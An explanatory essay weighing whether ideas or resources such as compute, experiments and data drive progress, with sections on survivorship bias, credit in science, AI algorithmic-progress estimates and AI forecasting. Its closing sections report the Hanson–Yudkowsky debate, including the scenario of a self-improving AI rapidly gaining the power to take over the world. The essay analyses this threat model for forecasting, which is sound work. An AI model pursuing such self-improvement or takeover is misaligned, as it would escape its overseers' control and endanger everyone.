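Academics seem to think that exceptional ability matters. *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* describes a survey in which 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines rated their agreement with four statements about success in their field, including that its top scholars need a talent that can't be taught. According to *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, the academics on average leaned towards agreeing in every field, while students in a later survey leaned towards disagreeing in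 nearly every field. In both surveys, physics and mathematics were among the fields with the strongest belief in brilliance.

This fits the idea that people who have succeeded by thinking overrate it, but it also fits the idea that professors know more than students about what top scholars are like. The two surveys defined success differently, which alone might explain the gap, and neither covered what produces new technology. Kunda (1990) pointed out about research on self-serving beliefs generally that people can reach a flattering conclusion because it seems plausible given what they already believe. For example, a mathematician who has solved many problems by thinking has some evidence that thinking solves problems.

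### One success in a hundred

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone because one doesn't see the failures. Suppose 100 people each test a different material for some job, and only one of the materials works. One person is certain to succeed, and interviewers will talk to that person rather than the other 99.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 had a theory about which material would work, that the other 20 picked blindly, and that the theories were all worthless. If this happens with 50 different inventions, about 40 of the winners will have had a theory. A journalist who interviews all 50 winners will conclude that 80 percent of them reasoned their way to the answer, even though those 40 described their thinking truthfully. The journalist could discover the mistake only by counting the failures. About 40 of the 4,000 people with theories succeeded, as did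 about 10 of the 1,000 without them, which is 1 percent of each group.

The published record could be even more lopsided. If half of the winners with theories write a memoir, but only one in ten of the winners who guessed does so, since a lucky guess gives them little to write about, readers will have about 20 memoirs about theory and one about luck.

People who really understood the problem would write memoirs much like these. If ten of the 100 people understand the problem well enough that each is ten times as likely as any of the others to choose the right material, the winner will be one of those ten about 53 percent of the time. Readers can't tell from the winner's story alone whether the winner was one of them. It helps to know how many people tried. *The Incerto Trilogy (excl. Bed of Procrustes)*, Njoo's notes on Taleb's books, gives the example of a fund that beats the market for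 thirty years, which is impressive if it was the only fund at the start and much less so if there were many.

Survivorship bias doesn't favour reasoning in particular. Someone who visits only successful laboratories will see a lot of expensive equipment and may conclude that money caused their success, having never visited the equally expensive laboratories that failed. Langley's aircraft, for example, was well funded and still failed. The error may tilt towards reasoning because the winners do the explaining, and they know what they were thinking but often know little about the attempts that failed.

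### What researchers tell reviewers

Researchers also have to persuade others to publish their work. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that AI researchers often overstate how much thinking drives their innovations. He said they credit an insight to a nice idea in statistical mechanics or an equation in physics, but that this is often "an ad hoc story" that makes the work more compelling to reviewers.

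Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) had made a similar complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They wrote that reviewers favour technical novelty, and that many papers therefore emphasise complicated designs when the improvement came from something else. Their best example is a study by Melis and colleagues of programs that predict text. In a series of papers, researchers had credited improvements to clever new designs. When Melis and colleagues adjusted the settings of all the programs equally carefully, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Adjusting settings is mostly trial and error, so in this case researchers had credited reasoning with what trial and error had achieved.

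Another example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Its inventors explained its success by "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely. Later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong, but by then other researchers were repeating it as fact.

Lipton and Steinhardt admitted that they had done such things themselves and were only speculating about the causes. They also chose their examples to make a point, so these don't show how common the practice is. In one of their anecdotes, an experienced colleague told Lipton, then a student, that a paper needed more equations to convince reviewers. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested a similar idea. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees rated two research summaries from 0 to 100, and one summary included an equation unrelated to the research. The equation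 raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science, but there was none among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Most reviewers of machine-learning papers presumably belong to the last group, so the experiment gives little reason to think that irrelevant equations fool them.

Reviewers seem to reward good presentation. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, examined over 28,000 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference and found that clearer writing went with a higher chance of acceptance, though clearer papers may also contain better research. Researchers also can't easily learn what reviewers want, because reviewers often disagree. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, cite experiments in which two committees judged the same papers, and one would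 have rejected about half of those the other accepted.

Researchers outside AI also feel pressure to tell a good story. In an interview for *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), an astronomer said some people feel that everything they publish must have "some interesting twists". This pressure doesn't necessarily favour explanations by reasoning, because a twist could just as well be a lucky accident. The story of the mould that drifted into Alexander Fleming's dish, for example, is one of the most popular in the history of medicine.

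*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) argues that theories devised after seeing the data can be as good as those devised before, or better, provided somebody eventually tests them on new data. But even if such a theory is true, it may have played no part in the discovery, and people who read the published paper will think it did.

### Names on patents and prizes

Under American patent law, only someone who helped conceive an invention counts as an inventor. Paying for the work or running tests under somebody else's direction doesn't qualify, however large the contribution. This applies whether the idea came from theory or from an accident, so the law favours the person who had the idea more than it favours reasoning. The Nobel Prize in physics has never gone to a bank or supplier, and at most three people can share it.

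When there are few places, many people who deserve one go without. The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* lists writers who never got one of the forty seats in the Académie française, including Descartes, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust. Merton called their position the "forty-first chair". In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he also argued that scientists who are already eminent get a disproportionate share of the credit when they collaborate or when several people make the same discovery independently. The effect is named after a verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have.

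Merton based the idea largely on interviews with Nobel laureates. Hill and Stein (2025) measured it in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Scientists who work out the structure of a protein deposit it in an archive, which usually keeps it secret for two to six months, until they publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either has published, both must have finished the work independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 percent of each pair's combined citations.

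So the winner didn't take nearly everything. But reputation made a large difference to how the teams shared the credit:

| Who published first | Winner's share of the citations |
|---|---|
| A well-known laboratory, ahead of a little-known one | 65 percent |
| A little-known laboratory, ahead of a well-known one | 46 percent |

A little-known laboratory that won the race still got less than half of the two papers' combined citations. This is strong evidence for the Matthew effect, because both teams had found the same thing at nearly the same time. Scientists also expect credit to be more concentrated than it is. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed on average that a losing paper would receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winning one, or 29 percent of the total, when the actual share was 44 percent.

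*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) concludes that, in some fields, a scientist who wants citations would do better to write the first paper than the best one.

These findings are all about how scientists divide credit among themselves. They support the complaint about lone geniuses much better than the complaint about reasoning, since the team that lost the race presumably reasoned as well as the team that won. Fame may still have an indirect effect, because famous laboratories tend to be rich. People who attribute such a laboratory's success to its famous director may be crediting the director's thinking for results that the laboratory's money paid for.

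Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to individuals but useful to science, because famous names draw attention to work that people might otherwise overlook. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) asks why scientists keep assigning credit this way if they themselves say it goes to the wrong people.

### Inside one laboratory

People can also overrate ability because of where they work. Suppose a researcher's output equals ability multiplied by equipment. Two laboratories each employ three researchers, with abilities of 1, 2 and 3, but one laboratory has ten times as much equipment.

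| Ability | Output in the rich laboratory | Output in the poor laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 |

Everyone in the rich laboratory has the same equipment, so ability explains all the differences in output among them. Someone who has spent a whole career there will have correctly observed that the best thinkers get the best results. Yet the least able person in the rich laboratory produces more than three times as much as the most able person in the poor one, and equipment explains the whole gap between the laboratories' average outputs of 20 and 2. Across all six people, the difference between the laboratories accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in output.

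Selection can also hide the effect of ability. If the rich laboratory hired only people with an ability of 3, they would all produce 30, apart from luck. Its staff might then conclude that ability made no difference, even though they were hired for it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence benefits other people, since smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise the production of things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him.

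In this case, comparing people within a group makes intelligence look less important than it is. Someone in a clever society benefits from their neighbours' intelligence, much as a researcher benefits from a laboratory's equipment, but comparing members of that society only with each other misses this shared benefit. So the same kind of mistake can lead people to underrate reasoning.

However, the national figures are weaker evidence than they look. Rich countries feed and teach their children better, which raises test scores, so wealth may cause some of the intelligence. Averages also tend to be more strongly correlated than individual figures because luck cancels out over millions of people. That would happen even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. One reader of Patel objected by asking, "Could someone with 70 IQ become president?" If almost nobody reaches a position without a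 certain amount of ability, comparing the people who hold that position will make ability look unimportant.

### Reasons to underrate reasoning

Some people dislike ranking others by ability, perhaps for good moral reasons. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* argues that education becomes less fair when people believe success requires exceptional intelligence. Fields whose members hold that belief most strongly tend to have fewer women. A teacher who accepts this has a reason to talk about effort instead, and might come to think that ability matters less than it does. But whether a belief does harm is a separate question from whether it is true. *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* describes the hypothesis behind this research as one about people's opinions, not about whether natural ability is really important. The results from the Mathematical Olympiad suggest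 that natural ability is important in mathematics.

Political and economic theories can have a similar effect. Someone who believes that free markets find solutions nobody could have planned will welcome a history in which traders and tinkerers improve things without understanding them. A socialist may prefer to credit public laboratories and the workers who built the machines. Hayek believed that inherited rules had served civilisation better than deliberate design, which could lead a person to see less design in history than there was. An economist who shared much of Hayek's outlook wrote in *Hayek and the Forces of History* that the last step in the argument seemed to require "a faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process".

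There is little direct evidence that either of these motives affects how people judge inventors. The best-supported reason for underrating reasoning involves no motive. It is that insight is harder to count than money or people. When Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, they agreed that nobody had a good measure of intelligence, although anyone could see the resources growing. Economists who study research likewise have decades of figures on spending and wages, but no comparable figures on the quality of ideas.

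Measuring some factors less accurately than others can distort results even when the economist has no preference. Suppose insight and spending contribute equally to progress, and projects with better ideas also attract more money, with a correlation of 0.5. The economist knows exactly how much each project spent but has only a crude measure of insight, such as citations, that is half noise. If both factors were measured exactly, a standard regression would give each a coefficient of 1. With the crude measure, spending gets 1.29 and insight gets 0.43. Spending looks three times as important because it picks up some of the credit for the good ideas that attracted it. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

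### What a motive can show

Someone's motive for making a claim is a reason to give the claim less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that an idea was decisive in a discovery, and the discoverer says it was. If discoverers say this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the chance rises to 60 percent. If they are so keen to please reviewers that they say it equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 50 percent. Besiroglu's remark therefore weakens the testimony of AI researchers, but it doesn't show that computing power mattered more than their ideas.

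The critic may also be wrong about what motivates people. Hayek blamed socialism partly on intellectuals who overrated rational design. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2006), found this unconvincing and argued that most socialists had an almost religious faith that socialism would make the world better. Several readers replied that the academic socialists they knew were just as Hayek described, but they offered only impressions. Even if they had settled what motivated socialists, they would still have had to look at planned economies to learn whether central planning works.

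## Has progress in AI come from ideas or from computing power?

AI is a good field in which to compare the contribution of ideas with that of resources, because researchers can test old methods with new equipment. They can train a program by the methods of 2017 on the computers of 2025 and see how much the newer methods add. Nobody can run a similar test on the steam engine by giving Thomas Newcomen a modern workshop. AI researchers can also count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as its training compute, and few inputs to any technology can be measured so exactly.

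### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). He looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation win "by a large margin". Researchers kept building human knowledge of a problem into their programs. This always helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and somebody overtook them with a more general method and a faster computer.

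Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they worked as if their computers would never improve. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. A method that can use the extra computation may look worse than an expert's rules at the start of the decade and far better at the end.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Many researchers had been trying to give programs something like a human understanding of chess. Sutton wrote that these researchers "were not good losers" and that they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. In Go, which has far more possible moves, researchers spent another twenty years trying to avoid search by using knowledge of the game. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the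 best players in the world, by combining search with learning, partly from games against itself.

Sutton thinks researchers resist because they enjoy getting results from their own understanding of a problem and don't enjoy finding out that it was unnecessary. Their resistance is better evidence than most that people over-credit reasoning, because they staked years of work on their belief. But Sutton chose the examples, and their details are less one-sided than his account. Deep Blue judged positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. Dropping human knowledge worked, as Sutton would expect, but the improvement came from a better method,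 not from more hardware during play.

The main objection to the essay is that general methods were themselves ideas, since somebody had to invent efficient search and learning from self-play. Within a week of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that the best image-recognition networks of the time relied on human knowledge, because their inventors had built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. Sutton partly accepted this point by recommending that researchers build in "only the meta-methods" with which a program can discover such things for itself, but choosing a meta-method still takes reasoning. So the essay supports a narrower claim than its admirers sometimes make. It is evidence that experts overrate what they know about chess or Go, but it doesn't show that they overrate reasoning about how to learn.

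### How much computation an idea is worth

Algorithmic progress means improvement in AI methods that achieves the same performance with less computation. Researchers usually can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much of the gain in AI performance came from added computation and attribute the rest to algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. GPT-4, from 2023, got 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, got 2.65. They then assumed that

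*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much ability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the method. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the larger and smaller models in each family with the same algorithms and data, so differences within a family should come from computation. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the computation raises ability by about 0.39.

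Once they knew *k*, they could calculate *b* for other models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a company would have to use about six times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)). So a company could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation.

The ability of the leading models was rising by about 0.55 a year. If 0.30 of that came from better methods, about 0.25 came from more computation, so the two contributed about equally. This counts against the view that AI progress is nearly all due to either computing power or ideas.

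But the split depends heavily on *k*. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain from methods, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. The share of progress due to methods ranges from just under half to almost three quarters. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain between 1-fold (no gain) and 50-fold when they also allow for statistical error.

Other estimates differ because they define algorithmic progress differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cites a twofold to sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that computation at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It concluded that computation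 was the main driver, but also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. A company's private methods count as algorithmic progress in the twofold to sixfold estimate but not in the 7.5-fold figure.

All these estimates also leave out abilities that the older methods could not have produced with any amount of computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold by 2019. That measurement starts with the 2012 program, so it excludes the ideas that made the program possible. Those ideas would be worth an enormous amount of computation, if anyone could put a number on them. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that new abilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency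 gains they had measured. This counts in favour of ideas, though computers were just as necessary.

### Ideas that only work on a large scale

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at any model size. They said they didn't have enough data to test this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier estimate by Besiroglu, Erdil and others, had judged departures from this rule negligible.

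The 2024 study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without various improvements. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models. Most of the changes they tested, such as different activation functions and optimisers, each reduced the computation needed by less than half, and the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains multiplied together.

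Gundlach and colleagues did find one change whose benefit grew with scale. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and underlies today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extended to the largest models of 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold reduction in computation. A second change, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text, gives a further 3.7-fold reduction. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

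| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 2012–2023 | Under 100-fold | About 1.5-fold at most |

The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the figure a lot. LSTMs might also have done better at scale if people had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers.

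If the pattern is right, nobody can divide the credit cleanly between ideas and computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *T* is training compute, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose both start at 10, so that *C* is 100. Doubling training compute alone raises *C* to 200, and improving the algorithms alone leaves it at 100, but doubling both raises it to 400. The usual method divides *C* by *T*, so it would credit better algorithms with doubling performance. They did have that effect, but only because training compute also doubled.

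The same paper offers another possible explanation for the small-model results. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large models because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed amount of computation, they might have looked for and found different methods. The experiments can't rule this out, because they tested only the methods people invented.

The measured rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers with a further improvement called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each word. This series gets about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this problem is small in practice, because AI companies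 probably compare each new method with one only a few months old, at close to the scale they are using. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess, because the companies haven't published the data.

### Data as a third candidate

Progress in AI can also come from better training text, which is neither a new algorithm nor more computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better text from that of changes to the models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them. Newer text improved the models as much as using 12 times the computation would have, and newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times.

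The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, perhaps because the models were small. The comparison also starts after the transformer was introduced, so it leaves out the idea with the largest effect in their study.

Data counts as a resource, but much of the gain came from choosing it better. In 2019 the researchers' text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. By 2025, people were training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han mention the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that people can find many such improvements simply by trying different data and seeing what happens. Their result therefore supports the view that people overlook resources and trial and error when they credit clever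 model designs.

Patel and Han warn against dismissing model research, which they think contributed mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable. Large models can become unstable during training or run out of memory, and much research went into preventing this. The benefits of that work hardly show up in experiments on small models. The need for such work also counts against a simple reading of Sutton, since a company can't just buy more computers and wait if its training runs keep failing.

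### What the AI companies have reported

AI companies have better data than outside researchers, and two of them published some late in 2026. A company first trains a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improves it by other means, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

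Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest recent statement in favour of ideas in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, so several years of rapid improvement apparently required at most about five times the computation.

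By comparison, Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than nine times as many. If the estimate is even roughly right, a company can stay close to the frontier with much less computation than its richest rivals. However, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

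Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports further evidence from Kaplan's article. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, and OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed this to such reasoning models.

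This is good evidence that a new method can matter more than better pretraining. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, and a reasoning model uses more each time it answers, so these comparisons can't show how well the model would have done with the new method but no extra computation.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed 13 of these models with a colleague. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

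A company can lower a model's loss with better methods, better data or more computation, so a sudden drop doesn't show which of them caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested a mixture of causes. OpenAI had gone about two years without successfully scaling up pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused computing power at once. That would produce a sudden drop even if researchers had been improving their methods at a steady rate.

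The measurements may also be less exact than they look on the graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how its models divide text into units, which can affect the loss. The post adds that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. So the seven-fold figure supports neither side, while the flat period before it fits Kaplan's view that what happens after pretraining matters a great deal.

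### Computing power for experiments

Training compute covers only the computation used to train the finished model. In their 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If they are right, attributing half of AI progress to algorithms understates the contribution of computing power, because some of that half came from experiments that only a well-equipped laboratory could run.

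The rule for dividing computation between model size and training text, for example, is an idea that is easy to state, but getting it right took hundreds of training runs. OpenAI researchers, including Kaplan, worked out a version in 2020, but it was wrong, partly because they had relied on small models. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some of them much larger, and found that companies should be using far more text.

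Other improvements came from trials whose results nobody could explain. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several small changes to it and found that some worked better. He gave no explanation in his paper and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of those changes, SwiGLU, is now standard. Estimates of algorithmic progress rightly count it as a better method, but it isn't an example of reasoning. The whole comparison is limited because it measures what methods contributed, regardless of how people found them.

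The transformer is the best counterexample to the view that major advances in AI come from computing power. It accounts for most of the reconstructed gains, yet its inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which many university laboratories could have afforded. The whole project used more computing than that, because an unknown number of failed designs came first. Even so, the inventors didn't need a giant computer to discover the transformer, although it took one to show its full value.

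Patel replied to Besiroglu and Erdil that smaller laboratories have overtaken richer ones, and some have. OpenAI was far poorer than Google when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, but noted in its report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which are the costs in dispute. And OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google invented and published.

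These cases and the 61-fold difference between developers are evidence against the idea that the laboratory with the most computing power wins. They are weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because a small laboratory can learn from a rich one's published experiments without paying for them. It might then overtake the rich one even if nobody could make progress without those experiments.

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on this. Greenblatt's model makes the rate of progress proportional to

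*L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *E* is the computation available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone raises the rate by 46 percent, doubling the experiments alone raises it by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, and so is the elasticity of substitution of 1 that the formula implies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applied this model to a recent dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that research at Anthropic sped up over the past year and, by Tadepalli's account, that AI caused 80 percent of the speedup. Tadepalli argued that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more computation, since they will have more ideas to test. Allowing for this added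 computation reduces AI's share to less than half.

That would be a clear example of giving workers credit that belongs partly to their equipment. But if Anthropic bought the equipment because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could also credit AI with the purchase. The formula doesn't show which way of counting is right. Outsiders also can't properly check the original estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

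### What people in the field expected

The evidence from AI about what people believe is thin and mixed. The chess and Go researchers Sutton described overrated their own knowledge. But when Hernandez and Brown told other researchers about the 44-fold gain in image recognition, most found it surprisingly high, so they had apparently underrated improvements in methods. Kaplan likewise wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, which is the opposite of the mistake people are said to make.

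## How does the disagreement change forecasts about advanced AI?

AI could make reasoning far more plentiful, and forecasters disagree about how much difference that would make. Many start by deciding what limited progress in the past, then estimate how fast AI will increase each input and judge how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. Someone who thinks reasoning was the main limit will expect rapid change soon after machines reason better than people, while someone who credits scale and exposure will expect to wait for factories, data and wide use.

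Suppose AI multiplies the amount of reasoning by 100 every year, while experiments grow by only 25 percent a year because people have to build the laboratories. The table combines the two using the earlier formula, with equal weights and a starting output of 1.

| After | Output if the elasticity of substitution is 1 | Output if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11 | 2.5 |
| Two years | 125 | 3.1 |
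| Three years | 1,398 | 3.9 |

In the last column, the extra reasoning raises output once, and after that output grows only about as fast as the experiments do. Two forecasters who agreed on everything about AI could therefore make three-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about 360.

History is a poor guide to this elasticity because reasoning and experiments have nearly always grown together. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked for a case in which a country at war had increased one input while the others stayed fixed. Erdil thought raw materials were a poor example, since a factory that runs out of aluminium can build a worse aircraft from another metal. He thought an army was a better comparison, because excellent generals with only 100 soldiers won't achieve much. He noted that the Spartans lost at Thermopylae, which Patel had brought up in response.

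### Small innovations or large insights

Forecasters also disagree about whether rapid change would begin in one place or across the whole economy. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself quickly enough, perhaps within weeks, to be able to take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because innovations are mostly small and come from many people.

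Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team set out to do this, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, but it should have pulled far ahead of everyone else if a few brilliant insights were enough. Hanson concluded that tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who make and use them.

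In 2010 he made the same point with a joke about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people had organised the city. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities and use it to enslave everyone else, because cities work by getting a great many details right.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the team's tools did too little to improve the minds that were making them. People invented writing and science with a brain they couldn't redesign, but an AI that could rewrite its own program would not have that limit. He also thought people take the brain for granted and give too much credit to rules such as "test ideas by experiment", which would be no use to a chimpanzee. This bias is the opposite of the one Ridley and others complain about, but it is also plausible. If people name the rare cause of an event,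 as Hitchcock and Knobe argued, they will overlook a brain that everybody has.

Hanson called Yudkowsky's forecast "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes". Even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold. Hanson thought that was nowhere near enough, and he saw no sign of such a series of insights in AI research.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw very well how AI would develop. Hanson suspected that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky called nearly all of that knowledge fake. He also scorned researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding how it worked. Today's language models do depend on an enormous stock of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learned it from text, using neural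 networks that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky later wrote that this approach had succeeded faster and earlier than his arguments had suggested.

Several companies have stayed fairly close together at the frontier of AI, which fits Hanson's view better. But Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that could redesign itself without much help, so it hasn't really been tested yet.

Hanson also expected fast change. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry, and forecast that the world economy would one day double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, so that no single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

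### How much of the human advantage is in the brain?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more exactly with a comparison from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For AI, we can think of *k* as the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

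If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *k*), or two improvements. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows until something else runs out. Yudkowsky attributed a *k* slightly above 1 to Hanson, which would produce steady growth like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to have a much higher *k*.

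Delays can matter as much as *k*. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late. If none had, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*. Yudkowsky granted that building new sensors and robots might delay a self-improving AI in a similar way. So someone can accept that AI will improve itself and still expect the process to take years.

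Much of Yudkowsky's case for a high *k* came from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it kept improving our ancestors' brains, and he saw no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If such a crude process could do this, he argued, researchers who were making themselves smarter should do it much faster.

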